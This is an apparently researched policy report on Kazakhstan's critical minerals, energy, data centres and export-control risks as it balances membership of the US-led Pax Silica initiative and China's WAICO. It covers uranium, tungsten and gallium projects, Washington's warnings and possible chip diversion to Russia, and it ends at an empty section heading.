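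Kazakhstan controls only part of the uranium mined on its territory. Kazatomprom's share of the 2025 output was 13,519 tonnes, just over half, and the rest belonged to foreign partners in joint ventures. Samruk-Kazyna's *Production and Extraction* therefore puts the company's share of world production at about 20 per cent. This figure is a better guide than the country's total share of 40 per cent to how much uranium Kazakhstan could direct to a buyer of its choice.

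#### From the mine to the data centre

Uranium goes through several steps before it can help to power a data centre, and Russia or China has a strong position in most of them:

1. **Mining.** Kazatomprom and its partners pump acid underground to dissolve the uranium, then extract a solid concentrate from the solution. Uranium One, part of the Russian state nuclear group Rosatom, has stakes in several of the ventures. China General Nuclear (CGN), a Chinese state company, has 49 per cent of another, Semizbay-U.
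2. **Conversion and enrichment.** Plants turn the concentrate into a gas and raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. Kazakhstan has to leave this to other countries. Russia provided almost 26 per cent of the enrichment that American operators bought in 2025, up from 17 per cent a decade earlier, according to EIA data.
3. **Fuel manufacture.** Factories press the enriched uranium into pellets and load them into metal assemblies. Kazakhstan does this in Ust-Kamenogorsk with French technology, but The Times of Central Asia reports that all the assemblies currently go to China.
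4. **Power generation.** American reactors produce about a fifth of the country's electricity. They feed it into a grid that data centres share with everyone else.

If American reactors burned uranium from each country in the proportions their operators bought it in 2025, Kazakh uranium would generate 5 to 6 per cent of US electricity. That share is substantial, but it has no special connection with AI.

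The main American problem is replacing Russian enrichment, and more Kazakh uranium would not solve it because Kazakhstan has no enrichment capacity. A 2024 US law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers possible until the end of 2027.

#### Russian and Chinese interests

China depends on Kazakhstan for uranium more heavily than the United States does. Kazakhstan supplied two-thirds of China's natural uranium imports in 2023, according to bne IntelliNews' *How Kazakhstan leveraged “uranium power” to hold reins in nuclear fuel dealings*. The Times of Central Asia reported that Asia took 56 per cent of Kazatomprom's sales in 2025, compared with 25 per cent for the Americas and 19 per cent for Europe.

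Chinese companies have also expanded their role in Kazakhstan's mines. In December 2024 Rosatom was selling stakes in Kazakh ventures to Chinese buyers, including a CGN-controlled company, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Russia nevertheless remains a partner and a customer. In August 2026 Kazatomprom agreed one sale to a Chinese state company and another to Uranium One, the latter for delivery to a nuclear plant in Siberia, as World Nuclear News' *'New realities' for Kazatomprom as demand accelerates* reported. Kazatomprom did not disclose prices or volumes.

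The Kazakh state can still limit its partners. New mining rules set a minimum stake for Kazatomprom in any venture to which it transfers a uranium licence. Rights can also revert to the state, as at the Akdala deposit, where a venture 70 per cent owned by Uranium One loses its rights when a 25-year agreement expires and Kazatomprom takes over the management, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom preparing Akdala deposit's next steps*.

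Sulphuric acid is a more immediate limit on output, as the mines need large amounts and have struggled to obtain it. Kazatomprom and its partners are building a new acid plant, but the contractor found possible fossils at the site and had to stop work on part of it. The company now expects the plant to open 6 to 12 months late, between the third quarter of 2027 and the first quarter of 2028, and expects no material effect on mining.

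### Beryllium, tantalum and niobium

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, a Kazatomprom subsidiary in Ust-Kamenogorsk, makes nuclear fuel pellets and processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium. These three metals are the Kazakh products most directly useful in electronics today. Manufacturers add beryllium to copper to make springy, conductive contacts for electrical connectors. Tantalum goes into small capacitors, which steady the voltage on circuit boards, and into thin layers that stop copper wiring from contaminating a chip's silicon. Niobium is also used in some capacitors, but most of the world's supply goes into steel.

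Few countries can process beryllium, so Ulba is more valuable than its tonnage suggests. Kazakhstan wants to expand this kind of processing instead of just mining more. Olzhas Saparbekov, a deputy industry minister, said in October 2026 that the country could supply 21 of the 34 raw materials that the European Union considers critical, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan targets 15 tons of gallium production per year*. Kazakhstan does not yet produce some of the 21.

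### The November 2025 memorandum and the tungsten project

The United States and Kazakhstan signed a memorandum of understanding on critical minerals in November 2025, around the time of President Trump's summit in Washington with the five Central Asian leaders. S&P Global reported the signing, citing a Kazakh ministry note. The signing came a month before Pax Silica launched and seven months before Kazakhstan joined, so the minerals relationship does not depend on the initiative. Such memoranda normally record intentions and do not oblige either side to buy, sell or lend.

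Its main test so far is a tungsten project that the two presidents announced at the same summit. Tungsten is extremely hard and has the highest melting point of any metal. Industry uses it mostly for cutting tools, with smaller amounts in aircraft engines and weapons. Chipmakers also use it for tiny electrical contacts. China mined about 82 per cent of the world's tungsten in 2024, which concerns the United States more for defence than for chips.

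#### Owners and reserves

Cove Kaz Capital Group, an American company, owns 70 per cent of the tungsten venture, and the Kazakh state mining company Tau-Ken Samruk owns 30 per cent. Cove Kaz beat a state-backed Chinese firm to the project with help from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Project Blue's *US investment firm wins bid to develop Kazakhstan tungsten projects* (2025). Cove Kaz completed the purchase in April 2026.

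The venture's two deposits, Northern Katpar and Upper Kairakty, are about 25 kilometres apart in the Karaganda Region. International Mining's *Cove Kaz Capital brings in DRA Global, ERM, Knight Piésold* (2026) puts their resources at 1.4 million tonnes of tungsten trioxide, the oxide the industry usually uses to measure tungsten. S&P Global gives 854,000 tonnes, and Project Blue gives reserves of 410,000 tonnes of tungsten, or roughly 517,000 tonnes of the oxide.

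Reserves are normally smaller than resources because they include only what a company can expect to mine at a profit. This helps explain the lowest figure but not the gap between the other two. The deposits are large by world standards on any of these estimates.

#### Schedule

Cove Kaz expects to finish its feasibility study by the end of 2027. Major construction could begin in 2028 and commissioning in 2029, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan launches Northern Katpar tungsten project in Karaganda*. At full output the two mines are supposed to produce about 12,000 tonnes a year, or 15 per cent of current world production.

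Reaching that level would probably take years. Mail.ru's *США и Казахстан могут заработать миллиарды долларов на вольфрамовом месторождении* describes a mine plan for Northern Katpar in which the first ore comes out in 2030. The mine would yield only 830 tonnes of oxide that year, about 1 per cent of today's world output, and would not reach its peak of about 8,000 tonnes until 2047. The feasibility study may produce a faster plan.

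Kazakhstan also insists on processing the metal at home. The industry ministry described a ban on exporting raw and semi-finished tungsten as a strategic condition of the deal, according to Fakti.bg's *Kazakhstan has banned an American company from exporting tungsten from the republic*. Despite the headline, finished products can still leave the country. Cove Kaz plans a refinery in Kazakhstan to make ammonium paratungstate, the form in which tungsten is commonly traded. This is an intermediate material, so the value of the concession depends on whether the ministry counts it as semi-finished.

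#### American finance

The project should cost about $1.1 billion. The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) issued a letter of interest for up to $900 million, and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) issued one for up to $700 million. Together these exceeded the estimated cost, which suggests how preliminary the letters were. Neither agency approved a loan.

In November 2026 it emerged that the agencies had no current plans to provide the money. Berliner Zeitung's *Wolframmine in Kasachstan* reported that a DFC official had told Reuters the project had not passed the first of four review stages. BAQ.KZ's *Американские миллиарды для месторождений в Казахстане оказались под вопросом* cited Bloomberg's sources as saying the lenders were worried about the deposits' commercial prospects and Kazakhstan's position between China and Russia.

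Cove Kaz disputes that this amounts to a rejection. It had not yet applied for construction finance and intends to do so after the feasibility study, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Cove Kaz*. The company also says it has secured funding for its current work and could turn to commercial lenders or customers. Its plan to wait for the study is reasonable, since lenders rarely commit to a mine without one. But the reported concern about Kazakhstan's neighbours is more serious, because no study can remove it.

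The project also has a political problem, because President Trump's sons Donald Jr. and Eric have an indirect stake of less than 1 per cent. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked EXIM about conflicts of interest. In the committee's *Warren Statement on Reporting on EXIM’s Backing Off Investments in Kazakh Mining* (2026), she called on Congress to ensure that the bank does not serve the family's interests. A future administration might therefore hesitate to support the mine even if the study is favourable.

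Delays are common in the wider American minerals programme. Tom Moerenhout, a specialist at Columbia University, said in The National's *Where does Trump's critical minerals strategy go from here?* (2026) that projects worth only $8 billion, out of roughly $30 billion announced, had begun paying out.

### Gallium

Gallium is more relevant to the AI industry than tungsten. AI chips consist mainly of silicon, but gallium compounds do some things better. Gallium nitride switches high voltages with little loss, so it is useful in server power supplies. Gallium arsenide can emit light efficiently, and some of the lasers that send data between servers use it. Radar also uses both compounds, which is one reason governments worry about China's near-monopoly on gallium.

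Eurasian Resources Group (ERG), a mining company in which the Kazakh state has a large stake, plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year at its alumina plant in Pavlodar. The plant processes bauxite, an ore that contains traces of gallium, into alumina, the oxide used to make aluminium. bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan set to climb gallium production ranking after ERG, Mitsubishi deal* reports that ERG will use its own technology to recover the gallium from the plant's process solutions. The investment is only $20 million because the plant already processes the ore.

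World gallium production was 760 tonnes in 2024, according to *ERG plans to produce critical mineral gallium in Kazakhstan next year*, so the Kazakh plant's 15 tonnes would add about 2 per cent. ERG says this would make Kazakhstan the second-largest producer after China; other countries produce very little. The plant's output could still matter to individual manufacturers, since China has restricted gallium exports since 2023.

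Bernama's *Mitsubishi to Begin Importing Rare Metal Gallium from Kazakhstan* (2026) reported that the Japanese trading house agreed in December 2025 to buy an average of 15 tonnes of gallium a year for several years. That is the plant's entire planned output, so none would be left for American buyers. The metal would still stay within the Pax Silica supply chain, since Japan is a founding signatory.

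Gallium production was due to start in the third quarter of 2026, but on 19 November ERG told Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov that it expected to begin in 2027, according to Ak Zhaiyk's *От автомобильных дисков до галлия* (2026). The project has a buyer, a modest cost and an existing plant, so it is still much more likely than the tungsten mine to start producing soon.

### The Middle Corridor

Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea, and its traditional routes to Europe cross Russia. The Middle Corridor avoids Russia. Trains carry goods to Kazakhstan's Caspian ports, ships take them to Azerbaijan, and other trains carry them through Georgia to the Black Sea or Turkey. Kazatomprom has used the route since 2018 to send uranium to Western customers without going through St Petersburg.

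The corridor is slower and more complicated than a direct railway. Workers have to transfer cargo between trains and ships, several countries' customs services are involved, and the falling level of the Caspian limits how much cargo ships can carry. The corridor carried about 4.5 million tonnes in 2024, far less than the routes through Russia.

These limits matter less for critical minerals than for grain or oil. A year's output of the gallium plant would fit in one shipping container, and 12,000 tonnes of tungsten products would need about 500. Buyers of these minerals care more about whether Russia could stop a shipment than about shipping costs.

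Askar Alimzhanov reports in *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) that the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) sees substantial opportunity in the corridor and has discussed opening a permanent office in Kazakhstan. But Chinese exporters also use the corridor to reach Europe, so improving it would help both the United States and China.

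### Electricity at home

Kazakhstan's government presents the country's energy supply as a reason to build data centres there. The case is strongest at Ekibastuz, where power stations stand beside some of the world's largest open-pit coal mines and can use cheap coal to supply electricity day and night. Coal generates roughly 60 per cent of the country's electricity, which may put off cloud companies that have promised to cut their emissions.

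Kazakhstan has little electricity to spare. In 2024 it generated about 118 terawatt-hours and used about 120, with Russia supplying most of the difference. Demand is rising, and many power stations date from the Soviet period. In November 2022 a breakdown at the plant that heats Ekibastuz left much of the city without heating in severe frost.

Data centres would add a constant load. Data Center Valley's planned first phase of 304 megawatts would use about 2.7 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity, more than the 2024 shortfall. The full gigawatt that the government wants by 2029 would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 7 per cent of national consumption in 2024. Kazakhstan can support this only if new power stations open on time or other users receive less electricity.

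ERG plans to start a seventh unit at its coal-fired Aksu power station in 2028 and a wind farm in 2029, but nuclear power will come too late for the first data centres. Rosatom is to build two reactors, with construction starting in 2027 and the first unit operating in 2034, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Kazakhstan - World Nuclear Outlook Report*. Each reactor would produce roughly as much electricity as a one-gigawatt data centre uses.

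World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan* lists proposals for two later nuclear plants with reactors from China's CNNC. American chips at Ekibastuz may therefore eventually run partly on power from Russian and Chinese reactors. The Pax Silica Declaration's wording on trusted networks does not clearly cover power stations, but American officials could still object to this dependence.

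### How much bargaining power this gives

Uranium gives Kazakhstan influence because nobody could replace its output quickly. When Kazatomprom lowered its planned production for 2026 by about 8 million pounds, it removed about 5 per cent of the world's expected primary supply, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazatomprom to lower uranium production in 2026*.

Kazakhstan has used this position to gain technology before. The Carnegie Endowment's *To Secure Kazakhstan’s Uranium, Chinese Players Were Compelled to Accommodate Local Partners* (2024) describes how the country traded access to uranium for foreign investment, technology and market share. The clearest result is the fuel assembly plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in which China's CGN is a partner. In exchange for giving China access to uranium, Kazakhstan gained the plant and a customer for its fuel assemblies.

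A similar exchange of uranium for American chips would be harder. CGN wanted stakes in mines, which only Kazakhstan could grant, whereas American operators can also buy uranium from other suppliers and keep stocks. There is also no sign that minerals influenced Firebird's chip licence for Ekibastuz, and Firebird also received a licence for Armenia, which has no comparable uranium industry.

If Kazakhstan stopped selling uranium to American customers, it would also lose a good part of its sales and its reputation as a reliable supplier. Uranium is therefore more useful for giving Washington a reason to want good relations than for extracting a particular concession.

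Competition between buyers helps Kazakhstan most before it signs a deal. The Chinese bid for the tungsten deposits gave the American side a reason to offer good terms, including processing in Kazakhstan. But China's presence also weakens Kazakhstan's position, because Astana cannot credibly promise to keep its minerals for Pax Silica partners when China is a neighbour, an established customer and an investor in the mines. If lenders also see the neighbourhood as a risk, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, Kazakhstan's location makes its projects harder to finance, even though it is part of what interests Washington.

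Alimzhanov expected Pax Silica to ease this problem by giving lenders such as the DFC a security reason to support Kazakh projects. Less than five months later, the DFC and EXIM were not pursuing the most prominent one, Cove Kaz's tungsten project. That may be largely because its feasibility study was unfinished, so a fairer test of his argument will come when Cove Kaz applies for loans.

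## Washington's warning and where the two memberships could conflict

The State Department has its own doubts about Kazakhstan's ties to China. On 14 August 2026, four weeks after the signing in Shanghai, Reuters reported that department officials had drafted a letter warning partner governments against joining both Pax Silica and a competing initiative. The department took a similar position publicly in October, but it has not yet said what would count as a violation or what would follow from one. The available evidence suggests that a conflict is more likely to arise over a data centre with American chips than over a mine, and that a contract with a Chinese or Russian company is more likely to cause it than the WAICO treaty.

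### The draft letter

Officials addressed the draft to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Partnership, including governments that had not joined Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They described signing the Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". They wrote that a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China.

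The undated draft had not been sent, and Reuters could not determine when the department intended to send it or whether officials might change it first. The department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", but an unnamed US official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways".

The phrase about conflicting expectations could rule out only initiatives that ask their members for something Pax Silica opposes, which WAICO has not publicly done. It could also rule out any Chinese-led AI body simply because China leads it. The unnamed official took this broader view, finding it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China designed to promote another.

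Reuters understood the penalty to be exclusion from the American coalition. But the draft does not define a conflicting commitment, set a deadline or provide a way to judge violations, according to a Tech Times analysis summarised by bne IntelliNews. Kazakhstan was the only known member of Pax Silica that would have had to reverse a decision to join WAICO, while for the others the draft was a warning not to join.

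American officials also seem to have raised the matter privately. According to the news site Cronos.Asia, Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asia, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Azattyq Asia, a Russian-language service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, cited the Cronos.Asia report. How the Kazakh side replied is unknown.

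### The October statement

In October the State Department told the Associated Press that a country could not be a trusted Pax Silica partner while "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Business Standard carried the report.

The statement changed Kazakhstan's situation because the department has now taken a position that its diplomats can cite and that banks and technology companies can take into account, whereas it could disown or rewrite a leaked draft. The department would also lose some credibility with other partners if it let Kazakhstan ignore the warning. However, the statement is not a legal rule and does not amend the Declaration or change the terms on which the Commerce Department licenses chips.

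The objection also changed, from membership of a rival body in the draft to substantive engagement in the October statement. The new standard may be easier for Kazakhstan to meet, since a government that has signed the WAICO agreement but does little in the organisation could argue that its engagement is not substantive. That argument would be much harder to make if Kazakhstan ratified the treaty or hosted WAICO's regional office, as it has offered to do. The new wording could also cover governments that never join WAICO but work closely with China on AI.

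There is no sign that Washington has acted on the warning. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, reports that the letter was still unsent on 9 November. The export rule that took effect ten days later left Kazakhstan's presumption of approval in place. American business has also stayed engaged. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, made his first visit to Astana's international AI centre on 23 October, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026).

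American lenders were reportedly uneasy about the tungsten project because of Kazakhstan's general position between China and Russia. This is the closest thing so far to a drawback of holding both memberships, though the unease wasn't specifically about them and the project's feasibility study was unfinished anyway.

### How Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and China responded

No Kazakh official appears to have answered the warning directly. The embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters, and Azattyq Asia in September and Alekeyev in November both found that Astana had made no public comment. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) also notes the official silence, but describes Kazakhstan as pushing back, based on the country's actions.

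On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research. It would analyse scientific literature and large data sets, test hypotheses and help plan experiments. The two countries are also working on DeepBas, a project to build specialised models for managing water, and engineers from Kazakhstan's national space company recently trained in China. Agreements like these usually take months to prepare, so they are poor evidence of defiance, but they do show that Astana did not think the report serious enough to postpone them.

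President Tokayev came closest to a reply in an interview with the Chinese news agency Xinhua, published around 1 September. He said that states should have fair access to modern technology and that Kazakhstan's approach was in line with China's, Azattyq Asia reported. He also called WAICO a significant step towards an open and effective system for coordinating countries' work on AI. He did not mention the draft letter, but he was still praising WAICO about two weeks after the warning became public, so he was evidently not preparing to leave.

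Uzbekistan was more direct. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, told a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, while China offered much cheaper open-source models. "And we would like to have access to both," he said. Uzbekistan could speak with less risk because it has signed the WAICO agreement but not the Pax Silica Declaration, so it has no Pax Silica membership that Washington could revoke.

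China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposed politicising trade and technology, and that doing so would "only stifle global AI advances". Azattyq Asia quotes the embassy more sharply, as calling on Washington to stop sowing discord by making countries choose sides. In October the embassy told the Associated Press that the US and China should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other".

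Beijing's position suits Kazakhstan because it does not require exclusivity. This is partly tactical. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. China's openness also has limits. Reuters reports that Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models.

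#### Did Astana miscalculate?

Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that Astana had miscalculated by not expecting Washington to draw a red line, though he did not consider joining both groups a mistake. He thought American pressure could easily backfire. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that pressuring Kazakhstan would fail. He expected Washington and Astana to negotiate because they already had agreements on minerals.

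Karazhanov bases his prediction partly on the view that the Chinese initiative offers open-source technology without restrictions, which is doubtful if Beijing limits access to its best models. His expectation of negotiations is more persuasive, because neither government has much to gain from a public ultimatum and the American position is vague enough for both to claim they have kept to it.

Astana also had some reason to expect American tolerance. On 29 January 2026, a Japanese journalist asked Jacob Helberg, the official who leads Pax Silica, whether countries including Kazakhstan were too much "on the fence" with China to join. According to the Hudson Institute's transcript, Helberg replied "probably not" and said that a country that wants to compete has to "meet people where they are". He added that minerals were "just not that sensitive" compared with semiconductor manufacturing.

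Earlier in the same discussion, Helberg rejected a purity test based on partners' past dealings with China, because the United States would "quickly run out of friends". He wanted to "trust but verify", with strict standards and specific safeguards. But he was speaking about countries that had good relations with China, almost six months before WAICO existed, and he did not promise that a partner could help found a Chinese-led AI organisation.

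### Where a conflict could arise

Helberg's remark suggests assessing the two memberships one layer of technology at a time. The Times of Central Asia does this and concludes that WAICO membership matters more for projects involving advanced technology, data or digital infrastructure than for ordinary mining and processing. It also notes that Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to computing power, public purchasing or controlled technology. The table's WAICO entries are therefore inferences from the organization's stated aims.

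| Layer | What Pax Silica expects | What WAICO could ask | What would create a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Reliable supplies that no rival can cut off | Probably nothing | A Chinese company taking control of a mine or refinery that Pax Silica partners had financed |
| Energy | Dependable power and protected infrastructure | Joint work on using AI to manage power grids | A Chinese or Russian supplier gaining remote control over a data centre's power |
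| Data centres | Trusted networks only, with sensitive chips out of reach of countries of concern | Computing time for members that lack it | Chinese, Russian or Iranian organisations using American chips in Kazakhstan |
| Models and data | Trusted models and protection of American technology | Shared open models, data sets and research | Kazakh partners passing sensitive data or American technology to a Chinese developer |
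| Technical standards | A shared understanding of what is sensitive and what infrastructure is critical | Common rules on safety and on how systems connect | Kazakhstan making a WAICO standard compulsory when American products cannot meet it |

#### Minerals and energy

WAICO is unlikely to cause a conflict over minerals, which are outside its known work. Washington is mainly concerned about ownership. In January Helberg gave the example of waking up to a headline that a partner's biggest port now belonged to a foreign military. The same reasoning could apply to a refinery. But American reactor operators already buy Kazakh uranium from an industry with Russian and Chinese shareholders, so Washington has long accepted considerable foreign ownership in practice. Conflict is more likely over a new project, such as the tungsten mine, if Cove Kaz fails to find American loans and sells part of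 its stake to a Chinese investor.

In energy, the risk depends on what a supplier can control. A Chinese transformer that works without an outside connection is a modest concern, but software that lets a foreign company switch off Ekibastuz's power supply would be much more serious. Huawei's memoranda with Kazakhstan's energy ministry make this possibility worth watching, although nothing connects them to Data Center Valley. WAICO could encourage similar projects, but Kazakhstan would still choose the contractor.

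#### Data centres

The risk of conflict is greatest in data centres because American law applies there as well as the Declaration's political language. WAICO aims to narrow the technological gap between countries, and sharing computing power is an obvious way to do that. Its members include China, Russia and Iran. If Kazakhstan offered them time on Nvidia chips, it would give countries of concern the access that Pax Silica is meant to prevent.

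This is less likely to happen at the commercial data centre in Ekibastuz, because Firebird is an American company that depends on its export licence and has a strong reason to keep such customers out. The state supercomputer, Alem.Cloud, is more exposed because universities and government agencies use it for free. Its roughly 500 H200 chips are below the November export rule's threshold for remote access, so Kazakhstan could probably lend the whole machine to a Chinese partner without breaching that rule, though other American restrictions might still apply. American officials would almost certainly regard such a loan as substantive engagement.

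Kazakhstan's planned research platform with the Chinese Academy of Sciences could become an early test. The platform will need computing power, and it is unclear where it will run. If the partners chose Alem.Cloud, Chinese scientists might be using American chips under an agreement unrelated to WAICO.

#### Models and data

Using Chinese open-weight models should cause less trouble, because other US partners do it too. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain, which has an agreement with Nvidia, has built a platform on one, the Associated Press reported. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told the AP that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses. If Washington accepts this from Japan, it would struggle to justify disqualifying Kazakhstan over AlemLLM, which runs offline in the country.

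The transfer of AI capabilities from the United States to China is more sensitive. American officials and companies accuse China of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Beijing rejects the accusation. Kazakhstan has access to American models through OpenAI's licences for teachers, and it separately has a joint venture with the Chinese company 01.AI. There is no evidence that anyone has combined the two. But if a Kazakh organisation used an American model's answers to train a system for a Chinese partner, Washington would have much stronger grounds for complaint than it has over Kazakhstan's signing in Shanghai.

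#### Technical standards

WAICO's clearest mandate is in technical standards. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said at a briefing on 17 July that China sought greater coordination of AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to the Astana Times article *Experts* (Haidar, 2026). A conflict would also develop most slowly over standards, because WAICO would have to agree on one, Kazakhstan would have to adopt it, and American products would have to fail to meet it.

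A standard for labelling AI-generated images, for example, need not favour either power, but a compulsory standard for network equipment that only Chinese suppliers met would push Kazakhstan towards vendors that Washington does not trust. Haidar suggests that AI could make interoperability as strategically important as alignment. That would suit Kazakhstan, but it requires Washington and Beijing to accept each other's systems, and the October statement suggests this is unlikely.

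#### The existing Chinese networks

Telecom networks raise a more immediate problem than any of WAICO's likely requests. In January Helberg said the United States had to compete for partners' data centres and telecommunications, including 5G and 6G, so that the world connects through a "secure and trustworthy architecture". Kazakhstan's mobile operators depend heavily on Huawei equipment, and leaving WAICO would not remove it. If Washington cares most about equipment, it may eventually ask for changes in the networks that serve American chips and let Kazakhstan stay in WAICO.

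### Diversion of electronics to Russia

American officials also have to decide whether Kazakhstan can enforce a promise about who receives technology. Trade data from after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine gives them reason to doubt it. *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* (2023), an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP and its Russian partner IStories, found that Kazakhstan's microchip exports to Russia rose from $245,000 in 2021 to $18 million in 2022. Its microchip imports rose from $35 million to over $75 million over the same period. Exports to Russia in 2022 equaled nearly half of that increase in imports.

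Drones followed a similar pattern. Kazakhstan imported so few in 2021 that they did not appear in its trade statistics. In 2022 it imported nearly $5 million worth, almost all from China, and exported $1.23 million worth to Russia. One Kazakh company, registered shortly after the invasion began, sent more than 500 drones to a Russian company with the same owner. The Russian company sold drones to organisations supporting the war.

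Assurances about how chips will be used can fail to keep them out of Russia. In January 2023 a German company shipped 2,598 microchips to Da Group 22, a Kazakh company founded in March 2022. The same month, Da Group 22 sent a shipment of exactly that size to Stek, a Moscow electronics trader whose main customer made equipment for the Russian military and police. The German company's lawyers said it had been told the components were for dashboard cameras and, in some cases, had certificates stating their intended use.

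Kazakhstan's foreign minister said in February 2023 that the country was trying to prevent sanctions evasion but found it "very difficult". Kazakhstan and Russia both belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, whose members trade without customs checks. Kazakhstan has since strengthened its controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Times of Central Asia cites legislation on controlled goods and an electronic system that tracks their movement. Tracking should help make up for the lack of customs checks, but only if officials investigate suspicious shipments and penalise the companies involved. OCCRP's figures end in early 2023, so they do not measure how well the newer controls work.

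The record is also an imperfect guide to how AI chips might be diverted. OCCRP traced ordinary electronic components, which traders can move by the thousand in small packages. A data centre has a limited number of large, expensive servers at a known address, so an inspector can count them. Diversion is more likely through remote access. No hardware would cross a border, so Kazakhstan's customs controls would not stop it and data centre operators would have to check their customers.

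#### Sberbank and Yandex

Tokayev's welcome to Sberbank and Yandex in November 2026 makes such checks more important. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and Yandex its main internet search company, and both develop large AI models. Washington placed Sberbank under full blocking sanctions in April 2022, and the bank sold its Kazakh subsidiary later that year. Yandex has not faced the same sanctions. But Sberbank and Yandex's Russian business are both based in a country under an American arms embargo, so either company would come under the November rule if it rented enough American computing power in Kazakhstan.

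The president's welcome does not show that either company has a contract, and there is no sign that either uses American chips in Kazakhstan. Selling Sberbank even a small amount of computing time would still be risky, because the United States can sanction foreign companies that materially support a blocked bank. American officials could also reasonably ask how Kazakhstan would keep the two companies' work separate from its American-equipped data centres. Russia is also a WAICO member, but Kazakhstan would face this question even if WAICO did not exist.

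### What Washington could withhold

Kazakhstan would immediately lose relatively little if it were excluded from Pax Silica, the penalty Reuters described. The ministry had hoped for larger benefits, and Kazpravda.kz's *Казахстан присоединяется к инициативе Pax Silica для развития AI-инфраструктуры* reported that membership could create new opportunities to finance infrastructure and technology projects. So far, American lenders have approved no money for the most prominent minerals project. Kazakhstan would lose the chance to join later stages of PaxPass and the Foundry School network, which is meant to train specialists in fields such as computational materials science and the use of AI in mining.

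As a milder option, the State Department could make Kazakhstan an observer in Pax Silica without ending cooperation. Azattyq Asia lists Canada, Taiwan and Estonia as observers. This change would support the principle that full members must choose, while keeping Kazakhstan in discussions on minerals. It is uncertain whether Astana would accept such a public demotion.

Export licences are a stronger form of pressure because buyers keep needing new chips. The Tech Times analysis cited the Emirati AI company G42, which removed Huawei equipment as it aligned more closely with the United States. That precedent is encouraging for Washington, but rebuilding a country's mobile networks is far harder than removing one company's equipment.

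Licences do not depend on Pax Silica membership, so Kazakhstan could in principle leave the initiative and still buy American chips. Washington could also keep Kazakhstan in Pax Silica but delay a licence because a data centre had a suspicious customer. Kazakhstan's access to chips therefore depends more on its checks on data-centre customers than on its membership of either body.

Withholding licences would harm American interests too. Nvidia and Firebird would lose sales, and Kazakhstan would have a reason to try Chinese chips. Other buyers might conclude that American technology is unreliable. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Secretary of State Marco Rubio has already told diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" in American products, after the White House briefly kept foreigners from the most advanced American models. Refusing chips to a partner because it had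 joined a Chinese-led organisation would make that talk harder to counter.

Tech Times argued that excluding Kazakhstan would undermine the diversification of mineral supply that Pax Silica exists to promote. This is true of future projects but less so of uranium, which American operators bought from Kazakhstan before Pax Silica existed and could keep buying after an exclusion.

### What Beijing could withhold

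Beijing has not threatened Kazakhstan over Pax Silica, but it could do wider economic damage than Washington. China is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's leading trading partners. It could slow border crossings, buy less from Kazakhstan, discourage new investment or send more of its Europe-bound freight by other routes. It could also press Chinese companies to stop maintaining the telecom networks. Astana learned how costly even a partial border closure can be during the pandemic, when Chinese restrictions left Kazakh exporters with long queues of freight.

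Such measures would also hurt China. It relies on Kazakhstan for most of its imported uranium, and many of its trains to Europe and the pipeline that brings it gas from Turkmenistan cross the country. Cutting investment would put existing Chinese projects at risk. Punishing a WAICO founder would also damage Beijing's claim that the organisation is open to all, just as it is trying to recruit American partners.

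For now Beijing has little reason to do any of this, because Kazakhstan's place in Pax Silica helps China argue that countries can join WAICO without giving up American technology. Beijing's calculation could change if Pax Silica asked Kazakhstan to take economic action against China, such as restricting Chinese investment or mineral sales. It could also change if Kazakhstan left WAICO under visible American pressure, although Beijing might then direct its anger mainly at Washington.

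Washington can block a few products that Kazakhstan cannot easily replace, just by leaving a licence application undecided. China has leverage over much more of the economy, but using it would disrupt trade that both countries need. Astana is unlikely to sacrifice its relationship with China for a place in Pax Silica. It has much stronger reasons to keep Chinese and Russian users off American chips, which would address Washington's most concrete concern without requiring Kazakhstan to leave WAICO.

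## Kazakhstan's attempt to influence international AI rules

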